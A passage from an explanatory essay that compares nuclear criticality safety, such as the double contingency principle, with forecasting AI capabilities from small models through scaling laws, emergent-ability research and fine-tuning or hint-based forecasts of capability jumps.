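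The shortage has become more pressing because many advanced reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. Seo and colleagues expect experiments to be scarce for new nuclear systems in general. *Participation in and Assessment of the Second DNCSH Public Workshop* reports that a joint DOE and NRC project, established through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, has funded work on 16 critical experiments to help fill the gaps. Nuclear Engineering International reports that DOE is supporting 15 projects on HALEU, involving six national laboratories, and that the data will be public. However, workshop notes published by NRC record the view that the industry already has enough data to license facilities and transport containers, and that more experiments would mainly reduce uncertainty.

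### Double contingency

A low k doesn't by itself make a process safe. The NRC's example is a vessel of dry uranium powder, which may be far below critical until somebody adds water. Natural uranium in ordinary water may have a k close to 1 but can never exceed it. The margin of subcriticality only covers errors in calculating k, so engineers need other protection against changes in the plant.

Under the double contingency principle in the standard ANSI/ANS-8.1, designers should arrange a process so that a criticality accident is possible only after at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions. In a process that handles fissile powder, for example, water might have to get through a sealed roof and then into a closed vessel. Analysts check that the process stays below the upper subcritical limit after any single change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't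 require them to show that a condition is subcritical if it can arise only through two or more such changes. If analysts wrongly judge two changes to be independent, they can therefore leave a dangerous condition out of the analysis.

Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose each of two failures has a probability of one in 1,000 in a given year. If they are independent, the probability of both is

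0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a flood or a badly written procedure, that produces both at once. The probability of both rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Making each failure rarer by the same factor would help less than the designer expects. If both became ten times rarer but a tenth still had a shared cause, the combined probability would fall by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

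The word "concurrent" also matters, because prompt repairs make two failures less likely to overlap. Suppose two failures each happen independently about once a century. They will overlap about once in 1.8 million years if staff find and repair each one within a day, but about once in 5,000 years if each goes unnoticed for a year. This is why the NRC wants companies that use a smaller margin for abnormal conditions to detect and correct those conditions promptly.

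Several of the accidents fail these tests. At Wood River Junction and Tokaimura, staff had given up the protection of small or narrow vessels before the final mistake. At Chelyabinsk-70, two men in a hurry did without several protections at once. The misleading telephone call at the Siberian Chemical Combine looks more like a coincidence.

Independence is easier to defend for physical protections than for people. A narrow vessel and a limit on the amount of material work in different ways, but both can fail if the same tired crew uses a different vessel and skips the weighing. Two people checking a calculation may use the same method, as the pair at Los Alamos did in 1952. Designers can look for single events that would defeat both protections, but they have no equivalent of a benchmark experiment to show that they have found them all.

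## What small models predict about larger ones

Developers can forecast the pretraining loss of a large model, often very accurately, from models that cost thousands of times less to train. This is the strongest evidence that premise 2 holds for AI. Loss starts falling in the smallest models and follows a formula that researchers can extend to larger ones. Forecasting what a model will be able to do is harder.

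### The scaling law for pretraining loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements of models of different sizes. The most widely used one is

L(p,d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here L is the pretraining loss, p is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and d is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Because text is partly unpredictable, the loss stays above ε, the irreducible loss, however large the model becomes. The term ζ/p^ι is the extra loss from the model's limited size, where ζ sets its scale and ι determines how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. If ι is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as much of this extra loss. Likewise, η and κ describe the extra loss from limited data.

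To find the five constants, researchers train many small models on different amounts of text and measure each model's loss. A computer then searches for the constants that make the formula best match the measurements. To predict the loss of a larger model they plan to train, the researchers put its p and d into the formula.

Training compute is roughly 6 × p × d operations, so a developer can also use the formula to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. When the budget is divided optimally, the loss above ε falls as a power of compute, with exponent ικ/(ι + κ). If ι and κ are both 0.3, the exponent is 0.15, and ten times as much compute reduces the loss above ε by about 30%.

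The relation 1/M = 1 − k follows from counting neutrons. The scaling law has much less theory behind it (some theoretical work predicts that ι and κ are equal), so confidence in it rests mainly on how accurate past extrapolations have been.

### Forecasts made before the result was known

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such extrapolations. In the first, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a one-variable version of the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and it was very accurate.

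The second forecast was of GPT-4's pass rate, the fraction of attempts that work, on Python programming problems from a set called HumanEval. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls roughly as a power of compute, and it extrapolated this trend to GPT-4 from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

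OpenAI fitted the law only to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given many attempts. It left out the rest because zero has no logarithm and very low pass rates take an enormous number of attempts to measure. The forecast therefore covered things the small models could already do occasionally, whereas a dangerous capability is more likely to resemble the problems OpenAI left out.

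Allowing more attempts makes weak abilities easier to see. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will solve it at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applied a law like OpenAI's to mathematics problems and found that the number of attempts allowed affects how predictable the score is. A developer could choose a number of attempts that makes the curve easy to extrapolate, but the forecast would then be about succeeding at least once in that many tries. Such success is mainly useful to someone who can tell which try worked.

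A more recent loss forecast comes from Marin, an AI research project. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters before training it. The actual loss was lower, meaning the model turned out better than predicted. For a safety forecast, that is an error in the wrong direction, even though a team that wants a strong model would welcome it.

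### Tuning small models

Researchers have often found that scaling laws fitted to small models are unreliable. Two of the most influential studies reached different conclusions about whether a developer with more compute should use most of it for a larger model or divide it evenly between model size and data. A later survey found that laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

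Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that the main cause is poor tuning. Before training a model, a developer has to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between steps. Choosing them badly leaves the model with a higher loss than it could have reached.

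The researchers trained models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, using hundreds of random hyperparameter configurations at each size. They fitted the law to the best loss for each combination of model size and amount of data. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to check their decisions along the way, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. These final models have eight times as many parameters as the largest in the fit and take about 64 times as much compute.

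With 4 configurations at each model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the law was still too noisy to estimate. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256. In the full experiment, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, the study's unit of loss.

Small models need this much tuning because good configurations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If someone tries four random configurations on the smallest model, there is a 72% chance that none will fall within that range. The measured loss will then be too high, by an amount that varies with model size. A detector whose efficiency changed between readings would cause the same problem in a nuclear experiment.

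The search is practical because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor. A single run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 such runs. Other choices mattered less than tuning, although reducing the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%.

This is good evidence for premise 2 as it applies to loss. Very small models follow a regular law, and at least some of the earlier failures came from careless measurement.

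### How far a loss curve can be extended

Lourie and colleagues also found that a scaling law that is accurate within the range of the data soon becomes unreliable beyond it. They estimated the law several times independently, each time from 128 runs at each of the four smallest model sizes. The curves agreed near the measurements and then spread apart, because the samples gave very different values for ε, the irreducible loss. Small models have losses far above ε, so they provide little information about its value.

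A made-up example shows how serious this can be when looking for a threshold. Suppose a developer measures losses of 4.00, 3.40 and 2.98 at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. These fit a law with ε = 2, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above ε by 0.7. Suppose the developer also somehow knows that models become dangerous at a loss of 2.3. The table shows what happens if the third measurement is wrong by 1%.

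| Third measured loss | Estimated ε | Forecast loss at 10²⁴ operations | Compute at which the loss reaches 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.95 | 1.60 | 2.03 | 2 × 10²² |
| 2.98 (correct) | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2 × 10²³ |
| 3.01 | 2.29 | 2.42 | 10²⁹ |

The forecast loss changes by less than 10%, but the estimated threshold moves by a factor of about 10 in one direction and more than 100,000 in the other. A real study would use many more than three points, so its errors should be smaller. But the problem would remain because the loss curve flattens as compute grows. Where the curve is flat, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the estimated compute threshold. An inverse multiplication plot falls to zero, so it usually crosses the critical value at a steep angle, and a small error moves the estimate less.

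*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page that fits scaling laws to small runs and checks them on larger ones, warns that leaving ε out of the formula makes the predicted loss too low at very large compute. For a safety forecast, that mistake is at least on the cautious side.

Uncertainty about ε can even change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the model in a workable range. When they let each design have its own ε, the fitted curves showed the older design overtaking the newer one at sizes beyond any they had tested. When both designs had to share one ε, the newer one stayed ahead. They preferred the newer design, partly because it did better near the measurements and was easier to tune. That is a sensible way to choose a design, but a developer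 looking for a distant threshold can't rely only on the part of the curve near the data.

### From loss to a task score

To forecast a task score, researchers often work in two steps. They predict a loss from the model's size and data or from its compute, and then use a second curve to convert that loss into a score. The second curve is usually a sigmoid, which is shaped like a stretched S:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

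A weak model has a high loss and scores b, the same as guessing. As the loss falls, the score rises towards a + b. The score is halfway between b and a + b when the loss is L₀, and s determines how steep the rise is.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a forecast of this kind by Meta for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For the first step, Meta measured how much probability its small models gave to the correct answers, and extrapolated from at most 10²² training operations to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used for its largest model. For the second step, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, trained with more compute than the small ones, to help fit the upper part of the sigmoid. The forecast was only slightly too low. However, a developer forecasting a capability that no model has yet reached has no older models to use in this way.

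In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used only small models to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained 16 small models, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute that went into the two larger models. On four multiple-choice tasks, their predictions for both larger models were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. Over all eight tasks, the average error was about 4 points. When they predicted accuracy in one step, without first predicting loss, the average error was more than 30 points.

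They had excluded two other tasks because the results were noisy. They also scored each question by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer. This format made the forecast possible, because in the more familiar format, where the model picks a letter, models show no ability until they have several billion parameters. A developer testing for a dangerous capability may not be able to change the format as freely, because the test has to resemble what an attacker would do.

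The second step is difficult even for multiple-choice questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the calculation from the probability of the correct answer to the final score. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong answer 0.25, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give them 0.40 and 0.45. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. A forecast based only on the probability of the correct answer would miss this.

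An early loss-based forecast of GPT-4's performance was less accurate than Meta's. The LessWrong post *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* looks back on its author's forecast of 79.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. OpenAI reported 86.4%. The forecaster had to guess how GPT-4 was trained, which made the problem harder than it would be for a developer.

### How many tasks are predictable

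*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to predict. The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), had proposed a law for average performance over many tasks and left individual tasks to future work. The two results are compatible because an average can hide a large change in one task. If one task out of 50 goes from 0% to 100%, the average rises by only 2 points, so an average is little use for finding a single dangerous ability.

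The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, not the share that could be forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted sigmoids as irregular because these curves are hard to extrapolate, but the forecasts by Meta and by Bhagia and colleagues were built on sigmoids. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore be predictable by the two-step method. Lourie, Hu and Cho also note that better techniques may overcome the problem.

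Their other results are harder to explain away. They compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that the groups' trends clearly differed on three. On one, a test of common sense, scores rose smoothly in one group's experiments but not in the other's, which used fewer answer choices. Another seemed to show no trend until they looked at models with a wider range of losses. A developer with only one set of experiments might not discover that the trend depended on such details.

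Noise accounts for part of the unpredictability. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 30 benchmarks and defined noise as how much a model's score varies between checkpoints (saved copies of the model) near the end of training. On ARC Challenge, a billion-parameter model's score varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. Forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's score from small models had larger errors on noisier benchmarks, but noise explained only about 43% of the variation in those errors.

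The result was stronger for a different question, whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as larger ones. The ratio of signal to noise, where signal means how widely scores differ between models, explained about 63% of the variation in how often the rankings agreed. This helps a developer choose between datasets, but it is less useful for safety because small models could rank two datasets correctly without showing whether either would produce a dangerous model.

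Measuring a better quantity can make forecasts more accurate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated one model's accuracy on ARC Challenge to later in its own training. The typical error was 13 percentage points for a curve based on ordinary loss and about 2 for one based on a different measurement of the model's predictions.

### Measuring an ability that small models lack

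The usual methods fail when every small model scores near zero, because there is no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the models help. The help might be the first part of a worked solution, the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on each word of the answer. The paper varies the amount of help and fits one sigmoid that predicts scores from both help and compute. The forecast is the curve's value for a large model with no help.

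This works because giving a model more help has roughly the same effect as using a larger model. It is perhaps the closest AI research has come to the inverse multiplication plot, since a model's progress can be measured even before it can do the task.

The main test used the law, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, to forecast how a model trained with 10²³ would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. A standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. When the tests also covered several model families and two harder benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, a standard law fitted to two small models predicted nearly 100% for a larger model that scored 12%. Hints reduced that error to 3 points.

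Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that such laws could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities, but they haven't tried them on safety tests. The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, and the GSM8K forecast used both by showing the solutions to the stronger model. For a weapons test, a worked solution would itself be dangerous. Using a harmless task of similar difficulty, as in Karnofsky's limit evals, might avoid this danger.

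Accuracy also depended on repeated training runs. When most compute levels had only one run, the average error on GSM8K was 10.2 points, and averaging over several runs reduced it to 3.3. The main results exclude cases in which every model in a family scored zero without help, since predicting another zero would be trivial. They therefore cover only abilities that at least one model in the family already had. A developer can't check a forecast this way before a dangerous capability has appeared anywhere.

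### The missing step

Even if a developer could extrapolate loss perfectly and knew that a planned model would have a loss of 2.2, the developer wouldn't know whether the model would be dangerous, because no theory identifies the loss at which a model can help somebody make a weapon.

The small models may not reveal it either. Suppose that their losses run from 3.0 down to 2.6, and that all of them fail every attempt at a hard test. A sigmoid with s = 20 and its midpoint at a loss of 2.3 fits these results, because it predicts a success rate of only 0.25% at 2.6. A sigmoid with the same steepness and its midpoint at 1.9 fits just as well. For the planned model, the first curve predicts 88% and the second 0.25%. A more precise forecast of its loss wouldn't help to choose between them. (If the ability appears abruptly, even the shape of the curve may be wrong.)

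Lourie, Cho and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that the relationship between loss and capability is "not always predictable or even monotonic", so a lower loss can sometimes go with a worse score. This matters little for their purpose, which is to find better designs without much compute. If two models with the same loss have the same abilities, the design that reaches each loss with less compute is better, whatever those abilities are. But a safety team needs to know which abilities come with which loss.

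Even if someone measured the loss at which a model becomes dangerous, that figure might not apply to the next model, because the relationship between loss and capability depends on the training data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and the same sources of text, but in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series performed differently on some tasks. They also found publicly available models with the same average loss but different scores.

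Average loss counts every token equally, although some tokens matter much more than others for a given task. Ge and colleagues weighted the tokens differently and could then predict task scores with a typical error of a few percentage points. They chose the weights by comparing models whose scores they already knew. To do the same for a dangerous capability, a developer would first need models that had it to different degrees.

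## Sudden jumps in capability

A developer can get early warning from small models only if something measurable changes before the ability appears. Pretraining loss changes smoothly, but some task scores stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether these jumps are real or come from the scoring method. The experiments in this dispute used toy problems or ordinary benchmarks such as arithmetic and exam questions, and none tested a dangerous capability.

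### Abilities that appeared at a certain scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects examples from published results, many of which used few-shot prompting, where the model sees a few worked examples before the question but gets no extra training. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero. The 13-billion-parameter model, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply on the same test at about 10²³ operations, four or five times as many, although both families are transformers.

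These jumps look sharp partly because there were few models to plot. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The largest model is about 13 times the size of the next largest, and these scores don't show what happened in between.

Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how a lack of improvement as models grow can mislead people. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google later got above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general kind trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold was at most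 about eight times the computation used to train GPT-3.

Methods for improving a model's performance can have thresholds too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those trained with fewer than about 10²² operations worse at new tasks, although other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models of a different type. A safety team that tried such a method on small models could therefore conclude that it was useless, then be surprised when it improved a large one.

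### How a harsh metric creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table also covers a task with 100 steps.

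| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 0.50 to 0.80 has improved a lot, but it still fails the ten-step task about nine times out of ten. A further rise to 0.95 is only half as large, yet it brings the success rate on the whole task to 60%. The same model would still fail the longer task almost every time.

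For a written answer, the steps are tokens. If the answer has n tokens and the model's loss on each is L, then it gives each correct token a probability of e^(−L), and its chance of getting them all right is

(e^(−L))ⁿ = e^(−nL)

A model's loss can fall smoothly while its chance of succeeding at a task stays near zero and then climbs. A small test makes the climb look more sudden than it is, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

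Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for a completely correct answer, scores on the longer answers jumped. They then scored the same answers by how many digits needed changing, and the improvement became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model got more answers completely right than chance would explain.

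Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that uses 39 main metrics. More than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two of these metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is correct. For the LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used a score based on the probabilities the models gave to the options.

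This supports premise 2. A developer who can measure small models' accuracy on each step could extrapolate it to larger models and then calculate the success rate on the whole task. OpenAI similarly forecast GPT-4's programming score by extrapolating the logarithm of the pass rate. If the threshold is one success in five attempts at a ten-step task, a model reaches it at a step accuracy of about 0.85, because 0.85¹⁰ is about 0.2.

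### Why the jump can still matter

Completed tasks can jump even when a model's accuracy on each step rises smoothly, and harm usually depends on completed tasks. A model working alone that can do only nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack hasn't carried out the attack. If its accuracy on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its chance of completing all ten rises from about one in nine to three in five. A graph of step accuracy would give the developer more warning of this jump but wouldn't make it smaller.

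Small forecasting errors also matter more on longer tasks. On a 100-step task, a success rate of 20% corresponds to a step accuracy of 0.984. If the developer forecasts 0.984 and the true figure is 0.994, the model will succeed 55% of the time. A safety margin that looks large in step accuracy may therefore be small in terms of task success.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. Models can sometimes notice a mistake and try again. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time at first, notices half of its mistakes and gets one more try at those steps. Its accuracy on each step is then

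0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.88

and it completes ten steps 28% of the time instead of 11%. A developer who measured only first attempts would see no change when the model learned to check its work.

Finding a smooth measure after a jump is also easier than using one to predict the jump. Wei and colleagues had already tried this on six of the BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers improved in models whose scores were still near chance, which was a kind of warning, but they couldn't tell from it at what scale the scores would rise. For a dangerous task, the developer may not even have a list of steps with one correct answer to each, since there may be many ways to do the task.

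### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Some jumps remain under smoother metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. When the training text, tokenization and architecture were fixed, models with the same loss did equally well on various tasks, whatever their size. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a particular value, under both continuous and all-or-nothing metrics.

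*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a different set of models. The researchers scored the academic test MMLU and a test of common sense by the probability the models gave to the right answer, and the jumps were still there. So the choice of metric explains many of the published examples, probably most, but not all.

A particular loss at which an ability appears would be the nearest thing in AI to k = 1. But physicists knew the value 1 in advance, while Du and colleagues could find their values only by testing models on both sides of them. The value can differ between tasks and change with the training data. Snell and colleagues compared two series of models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, that differed only in their training text. The V2 models started to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the V1 models, even when loss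 was measured on the same separate text. A developer who used V1 to set a safe loss for V2 would have set it too low, and V2 would have gained the ability before reaching it.

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling any of this emergence. They argue that in physics and biology, the word means that a large system has a new and much shorter description that still predicts its behaviour. Engineers can describe a fluid by its pressure and volume without tracking its molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. By this standard, k is a good example because it lets engineers ignore individual neutrons. A jump on a benchmark doesn't supply a quantity like k, so it is much less useful for forecasting.

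### Different results from the same recipe

Before training, a developer sets a network's parameters to random numbers and usually shuffles the training data. A number called the seed determines both the starting values and the order of the data. Most scaling studies include only one model at each size, which would be enough if the seed made little difference.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but the score of a typical model jumped when the successful group became the larger one. Someone who trained a single model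 at each size could have seen a jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

The split between successful and unsuccessful models remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so a harsh metric can't be the whole explanation. The successful group also appeared suddenly once models had three layers, although most models of that size still failed. Zhao and colleagues take three layers as the minimum size for learning the skill.

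Training 200 large language models would cost too much, so the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of existing models. They reset part of the final layers to random numbers, then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with half a billion parameters split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% (the level of random guessing) or more. With the same mixture, the models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or better.

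The group near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the split reflects how models answer more than what they know. Still, a model that scores zero on a test for a dangerous capability may only need a different format to show it. Training loss wouldn't have revealed the split, because it formed a single smooth cluster across the seeds. This limits what we can conclude from Du and colleagues' result, since models with the same loss may perform equally well on average while individual models differ a lot.

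The share of seeds that succeed changes gradually, so a developer could extrapolate it to get early warning of an ability. A few small models could also show the ability before it becomes typical, but finding them takes many runs. If one run in ten acquires the ability at some size, a developer needs 29 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. Even a perfect forecast would be a probability, such as a 30% chance that the planned model will have the ability, and the developer will probably train that model only once. Criticality engineers don't have this problem, because two identical uranium assemblies have the same k.

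### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training and what changes in the network when they do. They used Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to finish repeating a sequence of digits, and another was to continue a numbered list.

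Some of the smaller models never succeeded at the repetition task. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models succeeded, but at different points in training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. In a typical run, the probability given to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. A developer watching that probability would have had almost no warning, even though it is a continuous measure.

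The proposed explanation involves attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens affect the next prediction. A transformer has many attention heads, and each draws on earlier tokens in its own pattern. To repeat a sequence, for example, one head has to pick out the previous token and another has to find what followed that token last time. These patterns are sparse, meaning only a few earlier tokens affect the result. Until the model learns which ones matter, its performance may not visibly improve.

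Baherwani and colleagues tested this by taking the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump and putting them into the copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. They also trained small transformers on artificial problems where they knew which earlier tokens mattered. Even when a model learned a problem easily, making the sequence longer could stop it from making any progress in 10,000 training steps. When they nudged attention towards the correct pattern, the model learned almost immediately.

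This explains why the jump can be sudden and why its timing depends on luck. It also suggests that longer inputs or a different attention design could move the jump. But the evidence comes from models with under half a billion parameters and from very simple skills. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether this explanation applies to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Their patching test can't give warning by itself, because it needs a copy of the model from after the jump.

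Warning of a sudden jump requires a signal that changes before the capability appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, a well-understood skill. If a model has seen A followed by B and then sees A again, induction allows it to predict B. Researchers already knew that an attention head attending to the previous token usually forms before the skill appears. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds, and raised an alarm when such a head formed. The skill followed in every run, typically 975 steps later, or about 15% of the way through training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but gave only about 50 steps of notice.

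Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new models. It predicted a 300-step window in which the skill should appear, and was right in all 10 runs on a wider network and 9 of 10 on a different artificial language. Two other tests showed its weaknesses. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the rule gave a warning in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Also requiring an early sign of the behaviour eliminated these false warnings. In the other test, halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the warning and the skill. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that the skill would appear at about 1.19 times the step count of the warning, and this held in five further runs with another learning rate.

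Like Fermi's nightly readings, these measurements come from the same system that is about to change. For safety, a false alarm is also better than a missed warning. But Howe could choose the warning sign only because researchers had already worked out how induction works inside a transformer. They have no comparable account of how a model becomes able to plan a cyberattack or guide someone through making a weapon, so they don't know which parts of the network to watch.

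### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues found a way to forecast some jumps without knowing the mechanism. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. They noticed that fine-tuned models start to improve on a task at a smaller scale than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning examples lower that scale further. So they fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples and used the trend to estimate the scale at which models without fine-tuning would start to improve.

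First, they took saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, which did no better than chance, or barely better, on four benchmarks. They fine-tuned these copies on different amounts of data and found the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise for each amount. Then they fitted the formula

E = a × (log D)^b + C

where E is that loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and a, b and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. They checked the answer against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

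All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, but a difference of 0.1 in loss can mean a large difference in model size. A separate forecast for the LLaMA 2 models used APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the largest of them solved only 0.16% of problems. In that forecast, the ability was about 0.15 away in loss, which meant going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a stated range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because Meta hadn't trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

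To test how far ahead the method could forecast, Snell and colleagues removed the strongest of the weak models and repeated the forecast. They could predict the jump on MMLU from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 for the mathematics problems in GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for the common-sense test. The GSM8K result was a little unreliable, because one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

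A factor of 4 gives little warning, since it is between seven and eight months of progress at the ninefold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic gives as normal. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as the method's main limitation that it can't forecast abilities in models that are orders of magnitude larger. Snell and colleagues contrast the method with OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which worked across a factor of 1,000 but covered problems that the small models could already sometimes solve.

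The forecast also applies only to models that are prompted, whereas an attacker who obtains a model can fine-tune it. The threshold for a dangerous capability is then the smaller scale at which fine-tuned models start to succeed. A developer could use the same experiments to look for this threshold directly, but would need training examples of the dangerous task and would be creating models specialised in it.

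More recently, van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same idea using hints, varying the amount of help instead of the amount of fine-tuning data. Hints appear to allow forecasts much further ahead. On GSM8K, models trained with less than 10²² operations scored 0.5% to 2% without help. With hints from a stronger model, forecasts for the model trained with 10²³ operations stabilized once the largest model in the fit had about 0.2% of that compute, a factor of 500 less. The largest error was 6.6 percentage points, from models with 0.03% of the compute. Simpler hints, which show the model part of a written solution, were much less reliable on their own beyond a factor of 10.

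Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that it can be unclear which of two weak models is closer to having an ability. They ranked seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. The ranking by average score was almost unrelated to the ranking by how many questions each model got right at least once in 50 attempts. A developer looking for a trend in small models therefore has to choose a measure before knowing which one will predict the large model's ability.

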